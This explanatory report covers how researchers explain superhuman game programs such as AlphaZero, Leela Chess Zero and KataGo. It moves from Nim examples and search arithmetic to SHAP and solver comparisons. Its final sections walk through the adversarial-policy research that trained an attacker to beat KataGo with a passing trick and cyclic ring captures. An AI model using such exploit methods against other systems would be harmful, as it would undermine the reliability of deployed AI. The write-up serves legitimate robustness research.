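# Why superhuman game-playing systems are hard to explain: analysing their moves and analysing their internal computation

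## What is the difference between explaining a move and explaining how it was chosen?

AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games far better than any human. The AI laboratory DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Leela Chess Zero (for chess) and KataGo (for Go) are open-source programs with much the same design. Nobody wrote down these programs' strategies, which are encoded in millions of numbers adjusted during training, so anyone who wants to know why a program played a particular move has to work it out afterwards. Interpretability is the research field that attempts this for neural networks of every kind.

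Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) observed in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* that interpretability work on Go had focused on the moves that programs play and not on the "internal computations responsible for those moves". An expert can tell from the games of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo that it copes with ladders, which are capturing races that may run across the whole board. But the expert can't tell from the games whether anything inside the program corresponds to a ladder.

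This report uses three terms for different kinds of study. In a *behavioural analysis*, researchers study a system using only its inputs (positions) and outputs (moves and evaluations). In a *structural analysis*, they study what information a network's internal states carry, without showing that the network uses it. In a *mechanistic analysis*, they change internal parts of the network to find out which ones cause its output, and how.

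### Three programs, one move

Nim is a simple game that shows why you can't tell how a program works from its moves alone. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter on the table wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 counters. Of the twelve possible moves, only taking two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, wins against best play.

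A lookup table can produce that move. With heaps no larger than 3, 4 and 5, the game has only 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions, so a programmer can work out a move for each one beforehand and store them all (chess programs use such tables for endgames with few pieces left). On its turn, the program finds the row for 3, 4, 5 and takes from the heap of 3 rather than the heap of 5 because that is the move stored there.

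A full search finds the same move without any stored information. The program tries each of the twelve moves, then each reply, then each reply to the reply, until the heaps are empty. Eleven of the twelve moves give the opponent a winning reply. For example, taking the whole heap of 3 leaves 4 and 5; the opponent cuts the 5 to 4 and then copies every move in the other heap. The program plays the remaining move, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, because no reply to it wins.

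There is also an arithmetical way, which the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901. Write the heap sizes in binary and combine them column by column with exclusive or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 where a column holds an odd number of 1s and 0 where it holds an even number:

```
3     011
4     100
5     101
-----------
XOR   010   = 2
```

Bouton proved that a player who faces a total of 0 loses against best play, so the right move is one that leaves the opponent with a total of 0. A player can find it by XORing each heap with the current total. The 3 becomes 1 (011 with 010 gives 001), the 4 becomes 6 and the 5 becomes 7. Players can only make heaps smaller, so only the change from 3 to 1 is legal. The heaps are then 001, 100 and 101, and the total is 0 because every column has an even number of 1s.

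If the three programs are written to choose the same move whenever several moves win or none does, they play identically from all 120 positions, so nobody could distinguish them by watching games with these heaps. But they would respond differently to changes. With a fourth heap, the table program would have no entry to look up, the search program would take longer, and the XOR program would work as before. Corrupting the table's row for 3, 4, 5 would make the table program go wrong in that one position, but wouldn't affect the other two programs, which have no such row.

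Adding a fourth heap is itself a behavioural test, and a good one. But a bigger table would pass it, and no finite set of positions can rule out every table.

### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

"The program cut the 3 to 1 because that brings the XOR to zero" correctly explains why the move wins, whichever program played it, but it correctly explains how the move was chosen only for the arithmetical program. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the output, which here is the move.

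Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judges cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations, because they rate how convincing the explanations sound. If they already understood the model, they would not need explanations. This matters for games because a grandmaster who finds a comment on an engine's move persuasive has checked it against their own knowledge of chess, and the engine may have chosen the move in a different way.

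They also collected the assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness, without endorsing them. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This implies that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. The Nim programs are a counterexample, because a method that correctly reported "table" for one and "XOR" for the other would fail the test.

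Researchers still haven't settled how to test faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls this an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and must rely on proxies, which make different assumptions and can yield different verdicts. Every number in a neural network is open to inspection, but nobody can inspect the process in terms that a person could compare with an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and proposed measuring faithfulness by degrees.

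Like the hand-written Nim programs, networks that learn the same task from the same data can use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained small networks to add whole numbers on a dial with 59 positions, where the count starts again after 58, as it does after 12 on a clock. The networks they examined most closely laid the numbers out around a circle. One version of the network added the two numbers' angles, as a person reading a clock does. A slightly simpler version found the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and worked out which "slice" of the disc it fell in. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the simpler network's input to a single circle, the slice formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its output scores and the clock formula for about 75%.

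The sums themselves reveal little of this, but the scores behind them reveal more. In the slice network, but not the clock network, the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. How much a behavioural analysis can reveal therefore depends partly on how much of the output the analyst records.

### How an AlphaZero-style program picks a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The part that produces the probabilities is called the *policy network*, and the part that produces the estimate is called the *value network*, though in AlphaZero the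 two share most of their layers.

Training starts from random numbers. The program plays itself, searching 800 simulated lines of play before each move. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities shift towards the moves the search favoured and its value estimates shift towards the results of the games. For chess, this continued for 44 million games. Neither adjustment requires the network to calculate these probabilities and estimates in steps that a person could follow.

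The program's code does not hold the chess knowledge either. The same algorithm is used for all three games, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo's network has extra outputs, including a forecast of which player will own each point on the board. KataGo uses these outputs only to speed up training, not to choose its moves, so the forecast does not show how a move was chosen, though it might make an attractive explanation of the move.

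The search, called *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), explores continuations from the current position, guided by the policy and value networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, divides each simulation into four phases. It describes them for MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches inside a learned model of the game, but they also apply to AlphaZero. Each simulation moves down the tree of positions already examined (selection), adds a new position at the end (expansion), uses the network to estimate its value (evaluation), and passes that value back up the path (backup). After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most.

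During selection the search always takes the move with the highest score. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the rule for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot P(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after move *a*, P(a) is the move's *prior* (its probability from the policy network), n(a) is the number of visits to the move, N is the total number of visits to all moves, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The search visits moves with a high prior early on. Each visit shrinks a move's bonus, so in the long run the choice depends on Q.

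Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and c = 1. The policy network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2. The value network rates the positions after A at 0.1 and those after B at 0.5. In a real search these averages would change as the search goes deeper, but here they stay fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. An unvisited move has an average value of 0, and the search breaks the opening tie by choosing the move with the higher prior.

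| Visit | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | A |
| 3 | 2, 0 | 0.477 | 0.283 | A |
| 4 | 3, 0 | 0.446 | 0.346 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.420 | 0.400 | A |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.398 | 0.447 | B |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.427 | 0.745 | B |
| 8 | 5, 2 | 0.453 | 0.676 | B |
| 9 | 5, 3 | 0.477 | 0.641 | B |
| 10 | 5, 4 | 0.500 | 0.620 | B |
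| 11 | 5, 5 | 0.522 | 0.605 | B |

The search's first five visits go to A. The sixth goes to B and reveals B's value, and at the eleventh visit B overtakes A by 6 visits to 5. If the search stops there, the program plays B.

A commentator would say that the program played B because it leads to a better position, and the value network's scores support this, 0.5 against 0.1. That is a sound explanation of the move, but an explanation of how the program chose it also has to include the length of the search, because after nine visits the scores were the same and the program would still have played A. It has to include the prior too, since B would have been ahead after three visits if the policy network had rated the moves equally. It also has to include how the search scores unvisited moves. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, from the developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), explains that AlphaZero scores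 an unvisited move as a draw, whereas Leela starts from the average value of the position above and subtracts something. If the search in the example scored unvisited moves as losses (−1), B would get its first visit only at the thirty-ninth simulation.

The same thing happens in real positions. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, compared AlphaZero and Leela on a chess position in which the best move goes to d5. AlphaZero's policy network gave that move a probability of 10% and a move to d3 almost 30%. Leela's policy network ranked the d5 move first, at 23%. After searching 64 positions, both programs rated the d5 move highest. Their final choices don't reveal that the search changed the policy network's preference in AlphaZero but confirmed it in Leela.

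AlphaGo Zero also plays far better with search than its network does alone. The difference between two players' *Elo ratings* predicts their results against each other; a lead of 200 points means about three wins in four games. In the AlphaGo Zero tests, the full program reached 5,185, while the network alone, playing its most probable move without any search, reached 3,055. Taken at face value, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Even a complete explanation of the network would therefore not explain AlphaGo Zero. The network alone is still strong. It was rated just below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion. KataGo's later networks are stronger still, and Wang and colleagues rate them as competitive with top professionals even without search.

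A rising rating does not show what a network has learned. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, where the XOR rule gives the right answer for every position. With five heaps, the value network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones 90% of the time. With six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60%, and with seven it was about 50%, no better than chance. Yet the seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions kept rising until about the 420th round of training. Zhou and Riis call a player that wins from the normal starting position a *champion*, and one that finds the best move in every legal position an *expert*. A program can become a champion without becoming an expert. They attribute the difficulty to the XOR rule, under which the rest of the board is uninformative if even one heap is hidden, and they expect the problem to be general. Their network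 was small and its search short (100 simulations a move on seven heaps), so the result is stronger evidence about this program than about networks in general.

### Reading activations and changing them

In the two-move example, the explanation ended at four numbers, the priors and the values, all of which the network produced. A neural network computes in *layers*, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its *activations*. Researchers can record activations, and can overwrite them while the network is running.

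Recording a network's activations supports a structural analysis. Tomlin and colleagues did this for two Go networks, testing whether activations predict the terms that human commentators use. They noted that the method is correlational, so it doesn't show whether a network uses the information. For example, the full-search Nim program stores the heap sizes in memory, so anyone who inspects that memory can calculate the XOR of the heaps, even though the program never does.

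Overwriting a value is a stricter test because it yields predictions that can fail. Suppose an analyst stops the arithmetical program halfway through choosing a move for heaps of 3, 4 and 5, and replaces its total, 010, with 001. If the program works by XOR, it should now look for a heap that gets smaller when XORed with 1. The 3 would become 2 and the 5 would become 4, so it should take one counter from one of those heaps, a losing move that it would never otherwise make. The table program contains no such total to replace.

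Zhong and colleagues likewise found a gap between what one of their trained networks represented and what it used. Its internal representation of the numbers contained six clearly visible circles. The network still got 99.7% of the sums right when they kept only three of the circles, but only 16.7% when they kept only the other three. They suspect that the second three helped early in training but not later. The three useful circles run versions of one method in parallel and compensate for each other's errors, so an analyst who removed just one and saw little change could easily conclude, wrongly, that it did nothing.

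## What can be learned from the moves alone?

A behavioural analysis needs no access to activations. Its great strength is that it covers the whole program, including the search, which added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. Behavioural claims are also easy to check. Anyone who thinks a program favours a certain kind of move can test this by counting how often it plays that move in games nobody has examined yet.

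### Expert reading

The best-known expert study of AlphaZero is *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), which draws on games and evaluations that DeepMind had not published. According to Simon & Schuster's page for the book, there were more than two thousand of these games, while the public had seen ten. Sadler, a grandmaster, explains the games by theme, including "the march of the rook's pawn". Rook's pawns start on the two outermost files. During an attack, AlphaZero often pushes one of them up the board and leaves it close to the enemy king. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes the typical case, in which the enemy king has castled kingside and the pawn goes to h6, where it restricts the king's movement.

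Players have learned a lot from interpreting moves this way. Regan told ChessBase India that club players could try pushing their own rook's pawns. In *When Magnus met AlphaZero*, Nielsen (2019) reported that Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, considered himself a different player thanks partly to AlphaZero. These lessons are useful even if the explanations don't match how AlphaZero actually chose its moves, because a pawn on h6 hems in a king whatever made AlphaZero put it there.

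However, Sadler and Regan describe AlphaZero's play in terms that chess players used long before it existed. Their other themes include outposts, colour complexes and opposite-side castling. Keene (2019) reported in *Game changer*, a review of the book, that they concluded AlphaZero plays in the style of the former world champion Garry Kasparov. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero research, told Sadler and Regan that the network might learn features that help it to play but that people would struggle to interpret. An expert who reads games for familiar themes would probably miss such features.

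Choosing which game to show is also difficult, because one game can illustrate almost any story. In a game that the book calls "Endgame class", AlphaZero (Black) had advanced a rook's pawn as far as a3, and Sadler thought this pawn was one of Black's strongest assets. AlphaZero let its opponent, Stockfish, capture the pawn with a knight, and used the time to push a kingside pawn to g3, which helped to shut White's king in the corner. AlphaZero won, and the book lists the game as an example of sacrificing material to reduce the opponent's activity. If AlphaZero had kept the pawn and won, the same position could have illustrated the value of an advanced rook's pawn.

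Sadler and Regan write that "we cannot understand exactly how AlphaZero is thinking", but they offer two possible reasons for its unusual style. The first is its search. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of all the lines it has examined, whereas Stockfish takes its evaluation from the *principal variation*, the best line for both sides. The second is how it evaluates positions. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played added up separate scores for material, mobility and so on, while in AlphaZero's value network the worth of one factor can depend on another. Either or both could produce the style. To find out which, someone would have to combine one program's search with the other's evaluation and see whether the style depends on AlphaZero's search or its evaluation.

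The most famous move by a Go program is move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the period. Google DeepMind (2026) recalled that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game. According to a Google post from just after the match, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it.

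That estimate measures how surprising the move was to human players, not how AlphaGo chose it. The same post gives the same odds for a move played by a human, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss of the match. Rarity also doesn't make a move good, since a program that placed its stones at random would constantly play moves that no professional would consider.

The record of the game fits three explanations of move 37, which Google DeepMind calls a display of "incredible foresight". The search may have found a line in which the stone became useful. The value network may have rated such positions highly without any particular plan. Or AlphaGo may have steered the later fighting towards a stone that happened to be there.

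### Counting over many games

Counting across a large sample of games prevents researchers from picking one that suits their argument. Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025), in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, compared 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 tournament games between the engines Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. They wanted to measure *tension*, chess players' term for a build-up of threats that neither side has yet carried out.

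The tension of a position is calculated from a diagram of links. A piece has a link to every enemy piece it can capture, every friendly piece it protects, and every empty square where it could capture an enemy piece that moved there. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records these links. Roughly, it measures how fast the number of possible routes through the diagram grows as the routes get longer. If every link counts once, three pieces in a chain have a tension of √2, or about 1.41, and joining the two ends of the chain raises it to 2.

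Tension peaked higher in grandmasters' games than in engines' games, which Cerioli and colleagues attribute to the players' memorised openings. After that, tension fell faster in the human games, and the engines kept more pieces on the board. Total tension over the first 150 *plies* (a ply is one move by one player) rose almost linearly with human players' ratings. It was also higher for Stockfish at greater search depths, though with much more scatter. Each human data point is an average over 1,200 games, so the near-linear fit describes groups of players. In a single game, tension fluctuates sharply from move to move.

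A September 2026 news report on the study's publication in a journal, *ИИ удерживает в шахматах больше «стратегического напряжения», чем сильнейшие люди* (Antipov, 2026), included the researchers' warning that they had not shown that tension was a cause of the engines' superiority. Other coverage was less careful. The summary of Spektrum's article *Warum KIs besser Schach spielen als Menschen* ("Why AIs play chess better than people") gives the AIs' handling of complexity as the reason.

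Cerioli and colleagues lined up 200 decisive games from each group at the moment when one side gained an advantage worth about a pawn. Tension peaked shortly after that moment and then declined. Players who are ahead tend to trade pieces, so at least part of the decline looks like a result of winning.

They also simulated 300 games in which both sides moved at random, and these had higher tension than the engines' games. Random players captured about as often as engines, on 13.1% of moves against 13.0%, while grandmasters captured on 20.2%. When Stockfish looked only one ply ahead, the tension was far lower, and deeper search raised it again. So as play improves from random to superhuman, total tension drops and then rises. Some mixture of random and short-sighted moves should therefore match the engines' total exactly.

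The curves over time do differ between real and random games. In real games tension collapses soon after the peak and then levels off, whereas in random games it declines slowly. Cerioli and colleagues take the collapse as a mark of purposeful play, which seems right, but it occurs in both human and engine games. They explain the difference between humans and engines by suggesting that people simplify because their memory and attention are limited, while engines have no need to. The counts alone don't establish this explanation, and they present it partly as speculation.

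### Comparison with perfect play

A program can work out the correct moves exactly for a few kinds of position, so an analyst can identify mistakes in them without an expert's opinion or a stronger engine. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) applies this approach to the end of the game in Go, when most of the board is settled and only small, separate areas remain in dispute. The paper's solver analyses each area on its own and combines the results, which lets it solve puzzles that take more than 60 moves to play out.

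They started from 22 published puzzles in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used a modified version of each puzzle, with the same values but clearer borders between the areas. They made two larger sets from these puzzles. For the first, they played out nine of the modified puzzles perfectly and tested KataGo at every step (126 positions). For the second, they removed areas from one big puzzle (371 positions). The percentages below show how often KataGo chose a winning move with a weak and a strong network, averaged over five runs. "Search" means 100 visits.

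| Test set | Weak network alone | Weak, with search | Strong network alone | Strong, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles (22) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified puzzles (22) | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games (126) | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Puzzle subsets (371) | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The results in the last two rows are much better because the positions are easier. Many have between four and ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have one or two. Husna and Müller also had KataGo, with the strong network and 500 visits, play on against the solver, and it held the win in 90.8% of the games that started from the perfect-game positions. That is a surprising number of losses from won positions for the strongest open-source Go program, even though the positions come from only nine puzzles and do not look much like ordinary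 games. Husna and Müller recall a similar case in the board game Awari, where two top programs were thought to be nearly perfect until researchers solved the game and found that they chose a correct move 82% and 87% of the time.

More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one modified puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one. Testing the network alone, or at a single search length, would have missed this. KataGo's correct choice was mostly luck, because it reported high win rates for winning and losing moves alike and could not tell them apart. Anyone who saw only its move at 1,600 visits would have concluded that it had solved the puzzle.

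In most of the positions in the two larger sets, one move improves the player's position more than any other, though a weaker move may still win if the player is far enough ahead. On the puzzle subsets, the strong network with search always found a winning move in such positions, but it found the best one only 73.8% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo concentrates on finding any win, but they also say that the network has not learned the correct relative values of the moves. KataGo could therefore be identifying the best move without preferring it to other winning moves, or it could be misjudging the moves and winning anyway. Either could produce the same 73.8%, so the solver can establish which moves were wrong but not why KataGo played them.

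### Dividing an evaluation among the pieces

An analyst can also alter a position and see how the engine's evaluation changes. Saliency maps for systems that play video games use the same idea. Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* removes pieces from the board to work out how much each one contributes to the evaluation.

Simply removing one piece at a time gives shares that don't add up, because pieces depend on each other. SHAP (for "SHapley Additive exPlanations") uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine setting up the position from bare kings by adding the other pieces one at a time, and noting how much White's chance of winning changes when a given piece arrives. The piece's *Shapley value* is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival:

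$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n pieces other than the kings, S is a set of pieces already on the board when piece *i* arrives, and f(S) is White's chance of winning with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board. The fraction is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before piece *i*. Spinnato gets f by converting the engine's score into a probability, so that an even position counts as 50%.

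In Spinnato's smallest example, White has rooks on e3 and e4, Black has a queen on c6, and the engine rates the position as even. The three pieces can be added to the board in six different orders. The queen is added first in two of them, second in two, and third in two.

| On the board before the queen | White's chance before | White's chance after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings only | 50.0% | 1.7% | −48.3 | 1/3 |
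| Rook on e4 | 98.3% | 27.7% | −70.6 | 1/6 |
| Rook on e3 | 98.0% | 28.3% | −69.7 | 1/6 |
| Both rooks | 99.7% | 50.0% | −49.7 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum of the changes is −56 percentage points for the queen and +28 for each rook. Bare kings are a draw, which counts as 50, so the total is 50 − 56 + 28 + 28 = 50, the engine's rating of the full position. Shapley values always add up in this way.

Shapley values are easy to misread, however. Taking the queen off the actual board would raise White's chance from 50% to 99.7%, a change of 49.7 points rather than the 56 given by the queen's Shapley value. The Shapley value also takes other boards into account, and Spinnato points out that many of them could never arise from the game. If a board is illegal, the method tries switching the side to move, and if that fails it records a draw.

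The number of boards doubles with each additional piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings give 16,384 boards, which take roughly five minutes on a laptop and are about the practical limit. A full set of 30 would give more than a billion. The kings can't be removed, so the method can't give them any credit, even when the best move is a quiet step with the king, as in a position Spinnato shows from a grandmaster game.

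Within these limits, the shares can be informative. In one endgame, White's active rook is worth 56 points to White, while Black's rook, stuck behind pawns, is worth only 32 to Black. In another position, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because on several of the reduced boards White could give checkmate if the pawn were not in the way. When Spinnato compared Stockfish and Leela on a position from a Stockfish–AlphaZero game, both rated White's position as better, but Stockfish gave one white rook considerably more weight than the black queen, while Leela gave the two about equal weight.

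Spinnato describes the explanations as "locally faithful", which is a weaker claim than faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The shares in the example depend only on eight evaluations, so an engine that looked all eight up in an endgame table would get the same shares as one that found them by searching, just as the three Nim programs would all get the same shares. The analyst also chose pieces as the unit, and the engine may not evaluate positions in terms of pieces. The shares divide up the evaluation of a position but don't explain why the engine preferred one move to another.

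### Predicting positions nobody has looked at

Analysts who study a system's moves can state an explanation as a rule and test it on positions they did not use to form it. This is a good answer to the criticism that they are making up explanations to fit the moves.

Press and Golubev built a test of this kind for written explanations of engine moves. They took 100 positions from master games and had Stockfish play on from each, once after the best move and once after a weaker one. An explanation must be a *motif*, a short program that returns true or false for any position. It should return true for positions that follow the best move (good positions) and false for those that follow the weaker one (bad positions). The proposer sees four positions of each kind. Press and Golubev then score the motif on 24 others, including eight near misses, in which the game began with the best move but a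 later error threw the advantage away. The motif's score is its lowest accuracy across good positions, bad positions and near misses.

The near misses reveal explanations that fit by accident. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones, but it was just as true of the near misses, where the advantage had gone. A motif about an advanced white bishop attacking a square next to Black's king did much better, scoring 87.5%.

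The rook's-pawn theme could be tested in a similar way. A researcher would write down in advance the positions in which AlphaZero should push the pawn, then count how often those predictions were right and wrong in new games, using Stockfish's games for comparison. Sadler and Regan did part of this when they drew hypotheses about AlphaZero's style from its design and looked for them in its games. If the rule held up, it would be a finding about how AlphaZero plays, and critics could no longer object that it rested on a conveniently chosen game.

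Even a rule that predicted a system's moves correctly would not establish how the system chooses them. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning, and a rule that predicts the moves of one of the Nim programs predicts those of all three. A test of prediction also depends on which positions are chosen. New games between strong players resemble the old ones, and years of such games did not reveal the cyclic attack, which even amateurs can use to beat KataGo.

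## How did a serious weakness stay hidden in superhuman Go programs?

The cyclic attack exploits the rule for capturing stones, one of the first things a beginner learns. Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid. The empty points directly above, below, left and right of a stone are its *liberties*. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called *eyes*, is safe because the opponent can't fill both in one move. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

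A *cyclic group* loops round and joins up with itself. In this example, sixteen black stones (X) form a ring, with white stones (O) inside and outside it:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X O O O X O
O X O O . X O
O X O O O X O
O X X X X X O
. O O O O O .
```

The black ring of sixteen stones and the eight white stones inside it share one last liberty, the empty point inside the ring. Whichever player moves next can play there and capture the other's stones. KataGo often wrongly treats rings like this as safe when they are still some moves away from capture.

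### Training an opponent against a fixed KataGo

Wang and colleagues found the attack by training a program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo's network. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. And when the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's policy network instead of its own to choose the reply. The attacker could therefore query KataGo's network on any position, but had access only to its outputs.

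A program that starts from random numbers would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the attacker first trained against an early version. Whenever the attacker won often enough, Wang and colleagues had it play a later version or let KataGo search more before each move.

The first successful attacker won through a quirk of scoring. Under the rules KataGo learned, an area counts for a player only if no enemy stones remain in it, even stones that could not avoid capture. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, without capturing them. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% of the computation spent on training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while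 a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

The researchers repeated the training against the defended KataGo, and this time the attacker learned to capture rings of stones. Training the attacker took just under 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Attacker's win rate |
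|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only fifty games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The result is still remarkable because KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

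Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game. Before move 10, KataGo already estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the attacker started to build a square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it with stones that formed a ring by move 74. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring. For over a hundred moves KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that someone with a few months' experience might find, but at move 189 it became too late. In most games KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until near the end, often until one move before the attacker captured its stones.

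The attacker is a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it had a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the attacker. A single scale of playing strength, such as Elo, can't represent this cycle. KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

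Pelrine then learned the method from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. According to *Human games*, the project's page of game records, he captured a ring in all fifteen games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo, and won fourteen of them. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, a huge head start in which the extra stones are placed before the game starts. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap when he beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

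Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat the open-source program Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits, and other people have used cyclic attacks against several more programs. The trained attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, but its search assumed that Leela Zero would move like KataGo. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo, now believes he would have beaten it if he had known to play senseless moves on purpose. His claim is a guess, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo.

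### Why longer search did not remove the weakness

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it might have judged rings better or just made fewer of them. To test this, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games, each at KataGo's last chance to win, and varied the amount of search. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

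The attacker had adapted to opponents that searched more. Against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an earlier version of the attacker made the capture unavoidable an average of 6.4 moves before it happened. Against KataGo with ten million visits, the final version did so 8.4 moves before, so KataGo had to look further ahead to see the danger. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits. Given a billion visits on each position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

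If the value network rates an endangered ring of stones as safe, the search is unlikely to explore the moves that would save it, and it detects the mistake only in lines that come close to the capture.

### What is different inside the network

Wu had behavioural evidence that the ring itself caused the error. In comments under the 2023 post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he described editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring, the error went away, even when the stones inside stayed surrounded and the rest of the position barely changed. He also found the same error in three other Go networks.

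Wu suggested an explanation based on how KataGo's network passes information around the board. Each layer of this *convolutional* network updates a point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information spreads step by step. One way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total in one direction from stone to stone, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This works for a chain with two ends, because the count stops at the last stone, but in a ring the count returns to stones it has already passed and adds their liberties again.

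The ring in the diagram has 16 stones and one liberty. If the count travels clockwise, every stone has received the correct count of 1 after 16 steps. The count then rises to 2 after 32 steps and 3 after 48, although the ring still has only one liberty. To avoid this, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, so training put very little pressure on the network to learn the correct method.

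KataGo's error can't be quite this simple, because the network's input includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code. The network would presumably be overcounting something else, such as the liberties a group could still gain or its potential eyes. Wu said he was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but he had no direct evidence of the counting method.

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations. They made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in only one of them. They chose changes that didn't affect the best moves, which player was ahead or the safety of any group. Then they ran both positions through the network without search and compared the activations layer by layer. Each layer has 256 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every point on the board.

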